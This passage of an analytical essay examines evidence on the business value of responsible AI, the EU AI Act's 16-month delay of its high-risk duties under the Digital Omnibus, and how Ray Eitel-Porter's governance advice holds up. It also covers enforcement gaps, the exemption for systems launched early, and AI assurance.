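Most evidence on the benefits of responsible AI still comes from people inside companies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies spanning six years, all of which drew on practitioners through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. Such studies are good for learning how responsible AI work gets done and what obstructs it, but less suited to determining whether it is profitable, because practitioners seldom know what their company would have earned without it.

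EY found that companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth. But the executives reported both the monitoring and the growth, and a well-run company is likely to have more of each.

Two groups of researchers have used records instead of surveys. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted words about responsible AI in 2,452 earnings call transcripts from large American companies between 2011 and 2021. Companies whose managers gave the subject more attention went on to obtain more patents, and more influential ones. Patents are a more objective measure than an executive's forecast, but talk on an earnings call is weak evidence of what a company does, and managers who discuss responsible AI may work at companies that do more with AI overall.

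*Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,461 yearly observations of listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2023. The researchers searched the companies' patents for "human-centric" AI, meaning AI designed to support people and limit ethical risks, and cited Eitel-Porter among those who expect such AI to make organisations more resilient. Companies with more of it had steadier share prices, after allowing for market-wide movements. The link was weaker where the chief executive had a background in IT. Liu and colleagues say this AI reduces risk, but their data are observational, and a patent for a safer robot, for example, does not show that a company has a compliance programme. Both studies also end before any duty under the AI Act applied, so neither could compare companies that prepared early with companies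 that waited.

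## The law in force, its delay and his advice since 2024

The duties that Eitel-Porter had urged companies to prepare for were due to apply to hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and delayed the duties by 16 months.

### How the deadline moved

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. Under its version, the high-risk duties would have applied from December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, unless the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready sooner. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, objected in *AI omnibus* (2026) that this made companies' deadlines depend on the Commission's judgement.

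Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that by April 2026 Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had both adopted positions with the same two dates. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament gave it final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 and does not let the Commission bring them forward.

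The amendment took eight months, while DIGITALEUROPE puts the average for an EU law at about 20. But it came into force so late that no company could be legally certain of the delay until the last week of July.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. Member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and the technical standards were late. The standards matter because, under the Act, a system built to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

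### What applies now

The postponement covers only the high-risk duties. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models already applied, and most of the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Providers whose generative AI was on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to start marking its output as artificial. A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December.

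The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Companies must still take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

Since August 2026, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office have shared enforcement. The AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. The amendment gives it similar powers over some of the systems built on such models. AI Office officials may enter business premises, examine records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

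National enforcement looks weaker. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but DIGITALEUROPE reported in February 2026 that only a limited number had done so, and that several authorities did not expect to reach full capacity before 2027. A large model developer therefore has more reason to fear an inspection now than a bank or a recruiter does. A bank's AI Act duties for a credit-scoring system do not apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine it for neglecting them.

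### The dispute over the delay

DIGITALEUROPE argued that companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities. This argument is more convincing for providers than for deployers. A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but it has to show by its own methods that its data are good enough or its system accurate enough, and an authority may disagree. A bank that deploys a credit-scoring system needs no European standard to choose who will oversee it or to keep its logs for six months.

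The association also said that companies typically need at least 12 months to build a standard into their products and procedures after the EU formally cites it. By that measure, the new date is also tight, because any standard cited after 2 December 2026 leaves less than 12 months before the Annex III duties apply. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before those duties apply. The amendment calls on the Commission to have such support ready in time, but the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines.

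Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies have more time to do nearly the same work.

Other critics think the delay will let companies avoid compliance altogether. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply from 2030 in any case. A later start date therefore exempts more systems. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, since those carry the most duties.

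According to the amendment's explanatory text, the exemption also covers units sold after the date, as long as the provider had already lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model and the design stays the same. A company that sold its CV-ranking software to one customer in November 2027 could still sell it, unchanged, to new customers in 2030. DIGITALEUROPE defended this rule by arguing that counting individual units makes little sense for software and that some products take years to develop and certify.

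The number of companies that use the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often, and a vendor that freezes its design to avoid the Act will soon have an outdated product. But if authorities treat retraining or a new underlying model as a minor update, the exemption could last for years. DIGITALEUROPE has asked for a definition that excludes limited changes and updates. The exemption is awkward for Eitel-Porter's advice in either case, because it rewards a company for launching early, whether or not it has prepared to comply.

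### Governance without a deadline

Eitel-Porter's main work since leaving his full-time post at Accenture is the book *Governing the Machine*. He wrote it with Paul Dongha, head of responsible AI at the British bank NatWest, and Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, an American organisation that promotes responsible AI. EqualAI's *Governing the Machine Book Launch* (2025) gives the release date as 28 October 2025, three weeks before the Commission proposed the delay.

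The book sorts the risks of AI into nine areas, listed in *New book urges stronger AI governance for business leaders* (Hipolito, 2025). They are accuracy and reliability, fairness, explainability, accountability, security, privacy, the protection of intellectual property and confidential information, the effect on jobs, and environmental impact.

The first five of these nine risks correspond fairly closely to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Privacy falls mainly under the GDPR, and intellectual property under copyright and contract law. The high-risk requirements barely cover a system's energy use or its effect on jobs. A company that organised its work around the nine risks would have lost little when the dates moved, since much of the work serves other laws or the company's own interests. It would also have spent money on matters that the Act does not regulate.

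Eitel-Porter's case for governance has changed in the same direction, to an argument that does not depend on a legal deadline. In 2021 he expected a clear law to give companies the confidence to invest. In December 2025, in the Arkaro Insights podcast episode *How to Use AI Without It Going Wrong*, he said that governance is "the thing that allows you to innovate", because managers are less nervous about using AI widely when they know that the right people have asked the right questions.

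His examples only partly support it. At a conference in New York, he had heard Paramount's chief information officer say that the company gave staff AI licences, training, policies and guardrails, but they made little use of the tools. Use increased only after specialists met with each team and worked out what AI could do for it. Paramount already had much of what a governance programme provides, but its staff also needed practical help.

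Another example came from the ombudsman that handles complaints about local government and social care in England, where Eitel-Porter sits on the AI governance committee. The organisation has about 300 staff, and its first principle is that people make all the decisions. AI may sort the documents in a case, but an investigator reads and judges them. All staff had to attend a four-hour workshop, and the share who trusted AI rose from between 20% and 30% to over 90%. Higher trust is not always an improvement, and later in the same interview Eitel-Porter warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much. He cited a study in which researchers planted mistakes in an AI system's readings of medical images. The accuracy of less experienced radiologists fell from 80% to about 20%, and that of experienced ones to about 45%. A before-and-after survey of trust cannot show whether the ombudsman's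 staff would catch such mistakes.

Some of his practical advice fits the Act well. According to the episode notes for The Road to Accountable AI's *Ray Eitel-Porter, Co-Author of Governing the Machine* (2026), he recommends matching scrutiny to possible harm and asking what each system is meant to do, so that staff without technical training can identify the risky ones. The Act also classifies Annex III systems by purpose. On Arkaro Insights he said that whoever leads the work needs commitment, a budget and enough influence to make departments cooperate. For AI agents, which can carry out transactions as well as recommend them, he wants companies to set limits in advance, such as a sum above which the agent must ask a person. He added that a large company may need special software to track its AI, while a small one can manage with a spreadsheet.

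### A global baseline?

On Arkaro Insights, Eitel-Porter said it was "anybody's guess" whether the Commission's proposed postponement would pass. He attributed the proposal to a petition by European companies, pressure from the United States, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. He had once been fairly confident that the Act would become a worldwide standard, as the GDPR had, but he was less confident after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

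Eitel-Porter still saw a reason for multinationals to follow the Act. Running different procedures in different countries is expensive and hard to enforce, so a company may prefer to adopt the strictest rules everywhere. American companies face the same problem at home, where California, Texas and New York City have their own requirements. Shell, one of the book's case studies, starts from the strict standard and lets local businesses apply for exceptions.

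This reasoning worked well for the GDPR, but it weakens as the gap between the strictest rules and the others widens. If US law requires little of hiring tools, a company that applies the European standard there bears the full cost for no legal benefit. Shell's exceptions reduce that cost, but if many units obtain them, the company again follows different rules in different places.

The evidence that companies are following the Act worldwide is weak. In December 2025 Eitel-Porter mentioned "a couple of" American companies he had met the week before. By March 2026 he was saying that many multinationals treat the Act as a global baseline despite the uncertainty, according to the notes for The Road to Accountable AI. He may have spoken to more of them in between, but he gave no count either time, and companies that discuss governance with a specialist probably take it more seriously than most.

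In the same March interview he contrasted the Act with the deregulatory signals from the United States and doubted that the UK's middle course would influence other countries much. The description of The Business of AI's *Governing The Machine*, a podcast on which he appeared with Dongha, is more hopeful. It says the UK has a real chance to lead on responsible AI because of its regulators and legal culture, and suggests that an approach based on guidance might work. Both views could be right if the UK governs AI well at home but other countries don't copy its approach.

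All these interviews took place before the delay became law. Eitel-Porter was due to speak in Brussels on 19 November 2026, at the closing session of a congress held by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The agenda, IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2026), lists no subject for his talk. There seems to be no published account of the talk, or any public comment by him on the final postponement.

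### Letting customers see who complies

The delay also affects the argument from trust, which works only if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one. The Act provides two signs that a high-risk system complies, the CE marking and an entry in the public register, but companies now have until December 2027 to meet the rules that require them. Even then, the marking will often rest on the provider's own assessment, as it does for credit scoring. DIGITALEUROPE has lobbied to abolish the registration requirements and to drop the CE marking for software, which it considers a burden with little value for safety. If it succeeds, careful companies will lose the main official ways of showing customers that they comply.

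In an article for Tech Monitor, Eitel-Porter and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discussed AI assurance as another way to provide such signs. In AI assurance, an independent party checks that an AI system or its management meets a stated standard. They compared it with Lloyd's Register, which first published a classification of ships' seaworthiness in 1764. Merchants used the list to decide which ships to trust with their cargo, and insurers used it to set premiums.

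In the article, Eitel-Porter and Trager responded to a roadmap for AI assurance that the UK government published in September 2025. They welcomed its plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, which could lead to a professional qualification. They also approved of clearer procedures for developers to share information with their customers, and of a fund for new assessment methods.

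They criticised the roadmap for concentrating on the people who carry out assessments and neglecting the benchmarks assessors should use. Many benchmarks exist, and nobody has settled which is best, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product. Their second criticism was that the roadmap doesn't address how to certify AI products themselves, although a label is the form of assurance customers notice most easily. The government had considered certifying the assessment process but rejected it for now as too complex, slow and expensive.

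The first problem has to be solved before the second, because a label means little until assessors agree on what a product must do to earn it. To show the value of labels, Eitel-Porter and Trager cited research by TrustedSite, a company that sells trust badges for websites, in which 83% of consumers said they would be more likely to trust a site that displayed one. Badges may therefore attract customers, but a badge awarded after a careless check might attract them just as well.

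The comparison with shipping has limits too. A developer can update a model overnight and make last month's assessment obsolete, while a ship changes slowly. Insurers also lost money if the register was wrong, so they had reason to insist on accuracy, whereas an assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has reason to be lenient. Independent assurance could still supply what the argument from trust lacked in 2022, but only if customers or insurers have some influence over the assessors.

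### Early and late starters

The new dates make it possible to test the argument from time. The table compares a company that acted on Eitel-Porter's July 2022 warning with one that waited for the Act to enter into force and one that waited for the Commission to propose a delay.

| Work began | Months to August 2026 | Months to December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 49 | 65 |
| August 2024 | 24 | 40 |
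| November 2025 | 9 | 25 |

Eitel-Porter thought a large company might need two years or more to comply. If two years is enough, a company that began in August 2024 would have met even the original deadline. Starting in 2022 would have given it more room for mistakes but was not necessary.

If a programme instead takes three and a half years, as Accenture's later survey implies, the early starter would have finished seven months before the original deadline, and the company that began in August 2024 would have finished 18 months after it. The delay reduces that overrun to two months, which extra staff could probably make up. It also allows the company that waited until November 2025 to finish in time, provided that two years are enough.

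Many companies therefore benefited from waiting, though none could have been sure they would. A company that stopped work in November 2025 was relying on an amendment that became law only days before the deadline.

Some companies also gained because the rules changed while they waited. The amendment takes machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and has the Commission write equivalent ones into machinery law, so a manufacturer that had already prepared its files for the AI Act may have to revise them. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, for example by excluding AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, so a provider that had prepared such a component for a conformity assessment may have done so for nothing. Companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized can now use simplified technical documentation, so those that had already finished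 the full version did not need to write it. Companies that finished early also have to keep their documentation up to date for another 16 months before the law requires it.

Other work was useful whenever the delayed rules took effect. A company needed a list of its AI systems by February 2025 to check that it was not using a banned one, and by August 2026 to know which ones had to be identified as AI. Staff training became mandatory in February 2025. Contracts that oblige suppliers to provide information are useful under any version of the Act, and checks for bias help a company comply with discrimination law, which the amendment did not postpone. The Business of AI's description mentions that a company can protect such work from further changes by keeping its policies general and putting the details in internal standards beneath them. When a rule changes, the company then has to rewrite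 only the standard.

Several specialists have urged companies to use the extra time for work of this kind. Bartoletti (2026) argued in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance* that governance must outlast shifting deadlines. *Developments in Accountable AI*, from the American business school Wharton, likewise advises companies to "use the runway wisely". Efstathiou writes in *Half In Force* that lawyers and compliance staff have instead relaxed and quietly given their programmes a lower priority. She gives no figures, but her account fits the finding by Rakova and colleagues that decision-makers often act only under outside pressure, which the delay has reduced. A company that begins in December 2026 has 12 months until the Annex III duties apply, the minimum that DIGITALEUROPE says companies need to absorb a new standard.
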